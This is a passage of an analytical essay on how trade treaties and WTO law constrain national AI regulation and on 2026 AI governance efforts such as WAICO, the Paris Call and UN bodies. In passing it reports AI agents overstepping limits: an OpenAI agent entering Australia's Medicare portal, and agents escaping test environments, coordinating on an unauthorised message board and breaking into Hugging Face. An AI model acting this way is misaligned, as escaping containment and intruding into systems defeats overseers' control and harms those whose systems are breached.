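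Rahimian Bajgiran gives the subtler example of Quebec, which has cheap hydroelectric power that data centre operators want. If the province supplied electricity only to operators that accepted its rules on data, a trading partner might call this a disguised requirement to keep data in Canada. He wants the agreement to protect such conditions explicitly. The objection would be weaker if Quebec's rules covered only building security and accident reporting, since such rules would not affect where a company stored its data.

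### Clauses that mention AI

Clauses written for AI usually demand much less than the older clauses on software and data. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020. Under Article 8.2, members "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI, taking account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. A government would breach this duty only if it did almost nothing on the subject. In the preamble, the members recognise that the agreement and its rules must continue to evolve, so they could agree on firmer duties later (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Text of the DEPA*).

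CCIA's proposed AI annex to the USMCA shows what firmer duties might look like. Besides protecting weights, it would commit the three governments to:

- base mandatory requirements on risk, and avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage particular suppliers
- use industry-developed consensus standards, where available, when they put technical requirements into AI law
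- accept the results of conformity assessments done in one another's territory
- share the results of official testing where no standard exists yet.

Sharing test results would save money, and accepting foreign assessments could reduce the number of governments that need access to a model. The rule on thresholds would be more restrictive. A developer just above the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest could call the number arbitrary. Any exact threshold is open to this complaint, even one a regulator chose for good reasons. The annex would also give private standards bodies more influence over law than the WTO duties on product rules do.

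### The WTO agreement that left these clauses out

The United States promoted strict clauses on source code and data, then stopped supporting them at the WTO. In December 2017, 71 WTO members announced their interest in talks on electronic commerce, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. The first Trump administration had pressed for the talks. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew US support for proposals on source code, data flows and the location of computers. It said governments were still debating how to regulate technology and that trade rules should not prejudge the result. The same clauses remained in force in the USMCA.

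The Agreement on Electronic Commerce puts almost no limits on AI regulation. Its text, in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), mostly covers practical matters such as electronic signatures, invoices, customs forms and payments. It requires members to have laws on data protection and online fraud, but it has no article on source code, AI or the location of servers, and no general duty to let data cross borders. Members also promise to try to ensure that goods and, where applicable, services sold online are safe, which if anything supports product testing.

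The agreement's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions between members could matter more, because it would stop a member from putting a tariff on AI downloads from another member with weak safety rules. Members could still tax the product at home or block its sale, subject to their other trade commitments. A temporary ban on such duties had covered the whole WTO since 1998, but it expired on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

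In 2025, WTO members twice failed to reach the consensus needed to add the E-Commerce Agreement to the organisation's rules. In March 2026, 66 members decided to go ahead under interim arrangements. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did not join them. A 67th participant has since joined. The agreement takes effect after 45 acceptances, and the EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Participants hope to reach that point by mid-2027, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that Switzerland has opened a public consultation that runs until 28 January 2027.

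The e-commerce agreement's connection with the WTO is still in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan accepts the content but objects to using the WTO's director-general and secretariat without consulting all WTO members. At the same meeting in July, the United States said the pact was not a WTO agreement. For AI, this dispute matters less than what the parties to the agreement negotiate next. They must review it within two years of its taking effect, and Article 35 allows them to return to unfinished issues, which could bring back the source-code and data clauses. A party that disliked the result could refuse an amendment that changed its obligations, or leave on 60 days' notice.

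### Pressure without a lawsuit

No government appears to have brought a formal dispute over an AI law under the CPTPP or the USMCA. Panels have dealt with issues such as dairy quotas, car parts and genetically modified maize. So far, the United States has pressed its partners over digital rules mainly through tariffs and trade talks.

In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In a joint statement with the United States the same month, the EU agreed not to make online services pay internet providers for traffic. The EU kept its AI Act but later postponed some of the act's duties. Late standards are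 enough to explain the delay, and it is hard to tell whether American pressure contributed.

Canada came under pressure again in 2026. Rahimian Bajgiran notes that the US government's annual report on trade barriers listed Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud", which would keep government data under Canadian control. But according to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, Canada has presented the plan as government purchasing, which the digital chapter does not cover. The United States can therefore treat a policy as a barrier even if the treaty permits it. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so the threat of a tariff may influence it more than the risk of losing before a panel.

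AI testing could be the next target of US trade pressure. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton says a US investigation into discrimination against American technology companies covers Canada's online safety rules, and sees tension between Canada's commitment to evaluate AI models and the USMCA. Rahimian Bajgiran describes the industry's AI annex as a US proposal, but ICPA found no comprehensive US proposal on digital trade in published government documents and lists a side letter on source code and model weights only as a possibility. Such a letter could settle whether weights count as source code before any panel considers the question. Canada would do better to seek an exception for safety testing while negotiating the letter, because it would have little left to offer in exchange afterwards.

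## How did the postwar trade system leave room for national policy, and why did that room narrow?

The trade system behind these disputes originally placed much weaker limits on domestic law. In the 1930s, governments tried to protect jobs with tariffs, import quotas and devaluations, and their trading partners retaliated. The officials who planned the postwar economy wanted to reopen trade while leaving governments free to fight unemployment.

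### Control over capital

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members would fix their exchange rates but could change them to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term the treaty never defined. They would eventually have to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports, but Article VI let them keep controls on capital movements, such as investors sending money abroad for a better return.

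Those controls let governments set their own interest rates. Suppose Britain cut its rate from 4% to 2% to create jobs while American banks still paid 4%. Investors would sell pounds to buy dollars, and Britain would have to raise its rate again to stop the pound from falling. If Britain could stop them from moving their money, it could keep both the lower rate and the fixed exchange rate. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted this freedom to be permanent.

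### A charter that Congress never voted on

Trade was supposed to have its own institution, the International Trade Organization (ITO). In March 1948, 53 countries signed its charter in Havana. The charter covered employment, foreign investment, commodity prices and cartels as well as tariffs. President Truman sent it to Congress in 1949. Protectionists opposed it because they feared cheap imports, while business groups that favoured open trade objected that it had too many exceptions and protected investors too weakly. Congress never voted on it, and the administration gave up in December 1950.

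That left the GATT, which 23 countries had concluded in October 1947 as a stopgap. Truman could join without a new vote because Congress had already authorised him to negotiate tariff cuts. He had no authority to rewrite domestic law, so members agreed to apply most of the rules on domestic measures only as far as their existing laws allowed.

The GATT's main commitment was a "bound" tariff, which is a maximum. A country that bound its duty on tractors at 15% could charge 10% but not 20%. Members also had to treat each other equally, and most import quotas were illegal. Governments could otherwise regulate their domestic markets much as they liked, provided they treated imported products no worse than similar domestic ones. A country could ban a chemical without a supporting risk assessment or international standard, as long as the ban also covered its own producers.

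### Five ways out

Members could suspend even these limited commitments in some circumstances. Under Article XIX, the escape clause, a member may do so if an unforeseen surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. In 1950 the United States used the clause to raise duties on women's fur felt hats after a change in fashion helped foreign hat makers. Czechoslovakia complained, but a GATT working party accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how much the fashion would matter. Exporting countries that lose sales in this way may withdraw concessions of equal value.

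Article XXVIII lets a government raise a bound tariff permanently without showing injury. It must first offer the main exporters compensation, usually lower duties on something else. If they refuse the offer, it can still raise the tariff, and they can retaliate to the same value. When the European Economic Community raised its duties on chicken in the early 1960s, a panel valued the lost American trade at $26 million a year. The United States responded with a 25% duty on light trucks, among other goods, and the truck duty is still in force.

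Governments also break trade rules for reasons unrelated to protecting an industry. Article XX, on general exceptions, covers measures for purposes such as protecting public morals, protecting human life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. A health measure must be "necessary", and no measure may discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail or disguise a restriction on trade. In 1990 a panel accepted Thailand's aim of reducing smoking but rejected its ban on imported cigarettes, because Thailand still sold its own and could have banned advertising for all brands instead.

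Article XXI covers national security. In 1975 Sweden relied on it to limit shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas in 1977.

A government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling, because members adopted panel reports by consensus. Governments did this less often than one might expect. One that blocked a ruling could expect others to block rulings in its favor. The legal scholar Robert Hudec studied complaints from 1948 to 1989 and found that close to 90% of the well-founded ones brought the complaining country at least partial satisfaction. But blocking became more common in the 1980s, and a country with a strong case could never be sure of a result.

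### Embedded liberalism

John Ruggie's 1982 article *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change* explains why governments accepted this arrangement. Under the nineteenth-century gold standard, they had kept markets open and currencies fixed even when this caused unemployment at home. In the 1930s they had protected jobs at each other's expense. The postwar compromise, which Ruggie called "embedded liberalism", combined open trade with the freedom to cushion its effects. On this account, the exceptions made deeper commitments possible, because ministers had less to fear from agreeing to a tariff cut that they could suspend in an emergency.

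Ruggie thought the postwar trade rules left room for welfare states because the main Western governments shared a belief that they were responsible for employment. He was arguing against the view that American power explained the system. Power could explain why other countries joined, but a dominant state with different aims, such as a victorious Nazi Germany, would have built a very different order.

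This explanation fits rich countries better than poor ones. From the 1960s to 2004, rich governments used their freedom to protect their textile workers by limiting imports of cloth and clothing from developing countries through special agreements. They used some of their autonomy in ways that harmed Asian factory workers, whose governments had little power to object.

### What changed in 1995

The monetary half of the compromise broke down first. Fixed exchange rates collapsed between 1971 and 1973, and most rich countries removed their capital controls over the next two decades. IMF members still have the legal right to impose such controls, but a government that suddenly did so today could drive away the investors it borrows from.

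In trade, successful tariff cuts made domestic rules more important. The economists Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that average tariffs among the main GATT members were about 22% in 1947. By the late 1990s they were below 5%. If duplicate safety tests add 5% to an exporter's costs, they matter little next to a 22% tariff, but they cost more than a 4% one. Exporters therefore pressed their governments to negotiate over standards, subsidies and licensing. The agreements that created the WTO changed the system in several ways:

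| | GATT before 1995 | WTO from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic rules** | Mostly a duty to treat imports equally | Also limits on unnecessary product rules, a scientific basis for food rules, and minimum protection for patents |
| **Choice of obligations** | Separate codes on subjects such as standards, which members could decline | One package for all members, with a few exceptions |
| **Escape clause** | No fixed time limit | Normally four years, and at most eight for rich countries |
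| **Rulings** | Any member, including the loser, could block one | Members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, reject it |

The new duties extended to domestic patent law. Since the 1970s, India had not granted patents on medicines themselves, so its companies could make cheap copies of foreign drugs. WTO rules required India to grant 20-year patents on medicines by 2005. The old GATT might have stopped India from treating foreign drug companies worse than its own, but it would not have required India to pass a patent law.

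A country that wanted the tariff cuts had to accept the patent rules too. Staying in the old GATT was hardly an option, because the United States and the European Community were leaving it, and countries that stayed would lose guaranteed access to the US and EC markets.

Binding rulings also appealed to other governments as a way to restrain the United States. During the 1980s, the United States had used Section 301 of its Trade Act to threaten tariffs against countries whose policies it considered unfair. Japan, Brazil and the Europeans hoped that a court whose rulings the United States could not block would end these threats, and they gave up some autonomy in return for more control over how the United States treated them.

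### Rodrik's trilemma

Dani Rodrik thinks that governments went too far in the 1990s. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, sets out his trilemma and notes that the economist Lawrence Summers developed a similar one separately. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Under deep economic integration, trading across a border costs little more than trading at home. Differences between national rules therefore have to disappear along with tariffs.
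2. Sovereign states make their own rules, with no higher government to bring them into line.
3. In a democracy, the rules respond to what voters want, and voters in different countries want different things.

If states are both sovereign and democratic, their rules will differ and economic integration will stay incomplete. Rodrik gives the Bretton Woods system as an example, since it limited integration to protect sovereignty and democracy. A second possibility is for each state to adopt whatever rules the world economy rewards, as governments did under the gold standard, but this leaves voters with little to decide. The third is to move democratic politics above the national level, roughly as the EU does for its single market.

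Critics of the idea that integration takes choices away from voters point out that elected parliaments ratified the WTO agreements. The political scientists Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argued in 2009 that such commitments can even strengthen democracy. A well-organised industry can often win protection at the expense of millions of consumers, each of whom loses too little to campaign against it, and a treaty makes such protection harder to win. One reply is that a vote in 1994 is weak evidence of what people want now. A country can leave the WTO on six months' notice, but to escape one rule it must give up every benefit of membership.

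The other objection is that international rules have left plenty of room for national choices. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos. Canada had argued that safe handling would be enough, but the judges held that France could choose to eliminate the risk entirely. Public Citizen reported in 2015, however, that governments had succeeded in only one of 44 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions. That figure overstates how strict the system is, because a government often loses over a discriminatory detail and keeps its law after correcting it.

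Both objections weaken the trilemma but don't refute it. Rodrik claims that no country can *fully* have all three, and a country may be content with a good deal of each. The trilemma is therefore more useful for identifying what a government gives up than for deciding whether it has given up too much.

### The appeals court stops working

The United States had pressed for binding rulings in the 1990s, but later turned against the WTO's Appellate Body, which issued them. Some of its complaints were procedural. The Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its past rulings almost as precedents. The larger complaint was that it had invented obligations. WTO rules forbid judges to add to what governments agreed, and American officials thought the rulings imposed limits they had refused to accept in negotiations.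 By 2003, for example, the Appellate Body had ruled against US escape-clause measures on wheat gluten, lamb, steel pipe and steel.

The court's defenders replied that someone had to interpret the text, because negotiators had often left it vague when they could not agree. The United States had also won most of the cases it brought. The objections to the court's procedures were partly justified, but the problems could have been fixed without closing it.

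Governments had made WTO rulings almost impossible to block, but they still appointed appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, under President Obama, and all new appointments from 2017. An appeal needs three judges. On 11 December 2019 only one remained, and that judge's term ended in November 2020.

Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void". In January 2026, a panel upheld China's complaint about American tax credits that favoured clean-energy equipment made in the United States. It recommended that Washington withdraw them by 1 October, according to Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed, so members never adopted the ruling (WTO's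 *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). There had been 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Some members have joined a substitute appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), created in 2020. They promise to send appeals against each other to arbitrators and accept the result. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* gives its membership as 61, including the EU and China, and reports two resolved appeals. That count understates the arrangement's effect, since members may settle or accept a panel ruling when they know they cannot block it by appealing to a body that no longer functions. But the United States has not joined, so the arrangement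 does not cover disputes with it.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States blocked the group's request for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials said they had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds that in talks on reform, members' positions have converged only on helping developing countries use the system, with no reported movement even there since December 2024.

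At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on two sets of American duties, of 25% and 12.5%, imposed after Section 301 investigations, one of which had covered Brazil's policies on digital trade and electronic payments. The United States can delay a panel only once, but if it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States has therefore recovered much of the autonomy it gave up in 1995. Brazil has gained the same power to ignore rulings but lost its best protection against a larger country's tariffs, which it needed more than that power.

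### Who decides what threatens security?

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action either concerns nuclear materials or supplies for a military, including arms, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, no panel ruled on who decides whether an action meets any of these conditions.

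The first ruling came in 2019, in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It offered no defence except Article XXI, and said the panel had no authority to look any further. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that a panel could not review a security claim. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the ruling's main passages, in which the panel divided the decision between itself and Russia:

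- The panel decides whether an emergency exists. This means armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military or public-order concerns.
- The panel checks that the government acted during the emergency.
- The government defines its own essential security interests, in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely it must explain them.
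- The panel asks whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests. If so, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

Russia easily met the test because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation in Ukraine involved armed conflict. The panel supported its reading by citing the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate said that a broader exception "would permit anything under the sun".

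The test has critics on both sides. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith. Bloomberg's *WTO defies Trump with historic ruling on national security* reports that Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, thought governments should settle such matters politically. His concern is understandable, since few governments will change a security policy because three trade experts disagree with it. But if nobody can review security claims, a government can escape any trade rule by making one.

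Later panels were willing to reject security claims. In 2020 Saudi Arabia's security defence succeeded only in part in a dispute with Qatar over pirated sports broadcasts. The panel accepted that a break in relations could justify stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but saw no connection between security and the failure to prosecute the pirates. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". Asia Times' *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* (2023) concludes that general concerns about excess production or human rights were not enough to justify these measures. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeals. Only the Russian ruling has formal legal status, so a future panel could still take a different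 view.

### Could countries shut out unsafe AI?

Trager and colleagues propose that a group of countries refuse AI systems from any country without a safety certificate. This ban would treat similar products differently depending on where they came from, which Article I of the GATT forbids. GATS has a similar rule for services, and it generally applies even in sectors that a government never promised to open. The group would therefore need an exception.

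The security exception is a poor fit for certification, which is supposed to work before anything goes wrong. A foreign country's weak AI law is a political difference, not an emergency in international relations, and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would hardly count as one either. A wave of AI-run attacks on power stations might, even if no army took part. Limits on chip exports are more likely to qualify if the chips would supply a foreign military, "directly or indirectly". The exception also covers action under the UN Charter, but the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. The security exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA are broader because they do not require an emergency or list the permitted situations.

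The general exceptions offer a stronger defence, and a dispute over shrimp provides a close precedent. A 1989 American law barred shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that conserving turtles could justify the ban, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from uncertified countries.

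The United States kept the law but changed how it worked. It accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective, offered technical help and tried to negotiate an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, even though those negotiations had not yet produced a binding treaty.

An AI certification system could meet most of these conditions by accepting different laws that achieve the same result and giving every country a fair chance to qualify. Its weak point would be excluding careful developers because their governments regulate badly. Trager and colleagues intend this exclusion to put pressure on those governments, but the shrimp ruling counts against it. The importing countries could answer that an outsider can check a fishing net much more easily than an AI model, so a certificate from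 a trustworthy regulator is part of the evidence that the model is safe. Their case would be stronger if developers from uncertified countries could apply to a certified regulator for inspection. That would make the system fairer but reduce the pressure on those developers' governments.

The defence also depends on what is banned. A ban on systems that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly concerns human life, but a ban on cars designed with an uncertified model would be much harder to defend. Trager and colleagues' view that WTO law would probably allow the trade bans is therefore reasonable for dangerous AI systems but too optimistic for ordinary goods made with AI.

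A pending case may clarify how far importing countries can go. In September 2026 the WTO set up a panel on Russia's complaint against the EU's carbon border charge, which is based partly on emissions at the foreign factory and any carbon price already paid abroad (TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026)). But a ruling may not settle a dispute over AI. If a certified country outside the interim arrangement lost a case over its ban, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals, and keep the ban. The excluded country would have to accept the loss or retaliate without WTO approval, and a small exporter would have little to retaliate with.

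## Which governments want a binding body, and which refuse one?

WTO law might allow a group of countries to shut out unsafe AI, but no group has agreed to do it. Since 2024 governments have signed two AI treaties and several declarations. None creates an institution that could inspect a country's AI developers or punish a government for failing to regulate them.

Few governments have asked outright for a binding body. Türkiye came close in September 2026, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI in his speech to the General Assembly, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). A convention would bind every state that ratified it, but it could leave each state to judge its own compliance.

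### The American refusal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would now call AI "super intelligence", and promised not to stifle it. He also compared people who worry about AI to people who warn about climate change, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express.

The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". According to Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, Kratsios thinks the United States has already done enough to keep development safe, so he sees no need for a pause or new global structures. He also said that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the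 same for their own people.

The second reason is that voters can remove the people who make national laws. This argument works better for Americans than for most of the people Kratsios was addressing. Congress can require OpenAI to test its internal agents, but the Australian parliament had no practical way to do so before one of them entered the Medicare portal. The US government has also put pressure on countries that made their own choices, although Kratsios recommended "sovereign infrastructure" to the rest of the world in the same speech. It has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules and lists Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud as a trade barrier.

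The United States has accepted arrangements that leave it in control. The Associated Press reported that Trump signed an accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and could not be enforced in court. The US government also agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal. The channel could be valuable in an emergency because the two governments oversee most of the leading developers, but it gives other countries no right to information. If an American company's AI agent broke into another Australian server, Australia would still depend on the company or the US government to disclose it.

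### China's organisation in Shanghai

China wants an international organisation, but not one that would restrict its members much. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). More joined within weeks, and by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

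The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and technical standards. The functions he lists do not include inspecting or penalising members. Members' clearest duty is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. A member can leave on a year's notice.

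All members sit on WAICO's Council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of the whole membership attends. With 38 members, a meeting needs 26 governments, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. A government could therefore lose a vote to less than half of the membership. This would matter much more if WAICO began to make rules. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. That reading may be too generous, because the power to coordinate national rules does not obviously include replacing them.

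The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government has also accepted it and told its diplomats to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. After that notification, the agreement will need only one more state. Magliveras warns that in an organisation of three, two members could hold a meeting and one could take the decision. The latter could happen only if the other member abstained, because two-thirds of two votes means both. But he is right that so small a membership would defeat the purpose of a world organisation.

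The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) presents itself as a defender of national sovereignty. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, traces this position to a 2023 initiative in which China proposed respect for sovereignty in the use of AI. But in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China's idea of sovereignty in practice means letting states control information, and that WAICO will make this approach look normal.

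Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO's documents will matter so much. She expects Chinese norms to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure, which many countries are adopting because they are cheap and come with few licence restrictions. If a member's hospitals and ministries build their software around one supplier's models, the member could be unable in practice to adopt different safety rules, even though it remains legally free to do so. Countries that buy American models face the same problem. Blablová suggests that sudden changes in US policy on foreign access have made China look like the more predictable partner.

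WAICO's work on technical standards could also affect countries that never join, if its standards count as international under the TBT Agreement. WAICO membership is open to every state, but its Council must approve each application. A government that disliked a WAICO standard could cite *US–Tuna II* and object that the organisation is not open enough for its standards to count as international. The objection would probably fail if the Council admitted every country that applied.

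### The Finnish call and the Paris Call

Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, the day before Trump's speech. Twenty countries and the EU endorsed it, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, according to The Indian Express. The Norwegian government counts 22 leaders. The signatories ask developers to test their systems before release and give independent evaluators access, and ask governments to develop common safety standards. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new international institution. The United States, China and India did not sign.

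The Finnish call creates no legal duties and does not specify the new institution's powers. A government that wants inspectors can support it, as can one that wants an annual conference. This made a broad coalition easier to assemble, but the signatories have not yet faced the questions on which they are likely to disagree. Kenya has signed both this call and the WAICO agreement, and it has no reason to choose between them as long as neither requires it to change its laws.

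President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the next attempt. The Paris Call of 9 November, which the Dutch government published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed about companies and vaguer about institutions. Governments, researchers and developers promise to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to:

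- disclose what their models can do, along with their limits and known risks
- support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- keep a means of shutting down the systems they control, including during training and internal use.

Governments promise whistleblowers a safe way to report serious risks, and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage that crosses borders. The signatories say that sharing timely information about incidents is valuable, and that they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

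The Paris Call relies on safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a government that signs still decides how strict they are. The call contains no sanctions and does not specify who would judge a breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk and reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that it lacks enforcement power.

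If the Paris Call had existed in June, OpenAI, a signatory, would have been expected to have a way to shut down the agent that entered the Medicare portal. But the call would have set no deadline for telling Services Australia, and nobody could have penalised the company for taking 83 days.

The Dutch text lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so others may have signed afterwards. Google, Meta and China had not signed by 10 November. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

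In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron proposed enforcing the Paris Call by making agreement to its principles a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. This would give companies that have not signed a reason to do so, but the text is so general that they could sign it and change very little. Before governments could exclude a company for breaking its promises, they would have to agree on what "rigorous" safety standards require, which the Paris Call left unsettled. France could not impose the condition alone, because EU law largely determines who may sell AI there.

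The supporters also have different plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed the General Assembly to the Hiroshima AI Process, which already has a code of conduct for developers of generative AI. If governments settle for that code, they may never design an institution.

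### A treaty with large exceptions

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) goes further than any other treaty in binding governments on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Countries that join must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

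The convention leaves members much freedom. Article 3 does not require a government to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights or democracy. Each government can address the risks from private companies by applying the convention's duties to them directly or by taking other suitable measures. Members report to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss a member's weak law but has no power to strike it down.

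These exceptions matter particularly for advanced AI because a government could rely on the national security exception for a model that its intelligence agency uses to find flaws in foreign networks, even if the model would be dangerous in other hands. Governments that would never let an outsider examine such work can still join the convention, but it then does little to govern some of the systems that worry their neighbours most. WAICO avoids the same difficulty by covering only civilian AI.

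The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras wrote that August that nobody had. Ratifying probably reduced the EU's autonomy only slightly, since its own AI Act already covers much of the same ground. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but signing alone does not bind them.

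### The United Nations

The UN's two new AI bodies have no power over national law. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all governments together to talk. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding law and that the UN is not discussing a treaty.

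The panel has at least worked quickly. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published an independent account of the attack before the General Assembly opened in September. Governments with no AI specialists could therefore read it before their ministers spoke, though no government had to act on it.

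The Security Council can bind every UN member if it finds a threat to international peace. On 23 September France, as the Council's president, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the Center on International Cooperation describes their positions as opposite.

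At the end of the summit that the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", and he wants one within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He did not say that it should be binding. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading governments.

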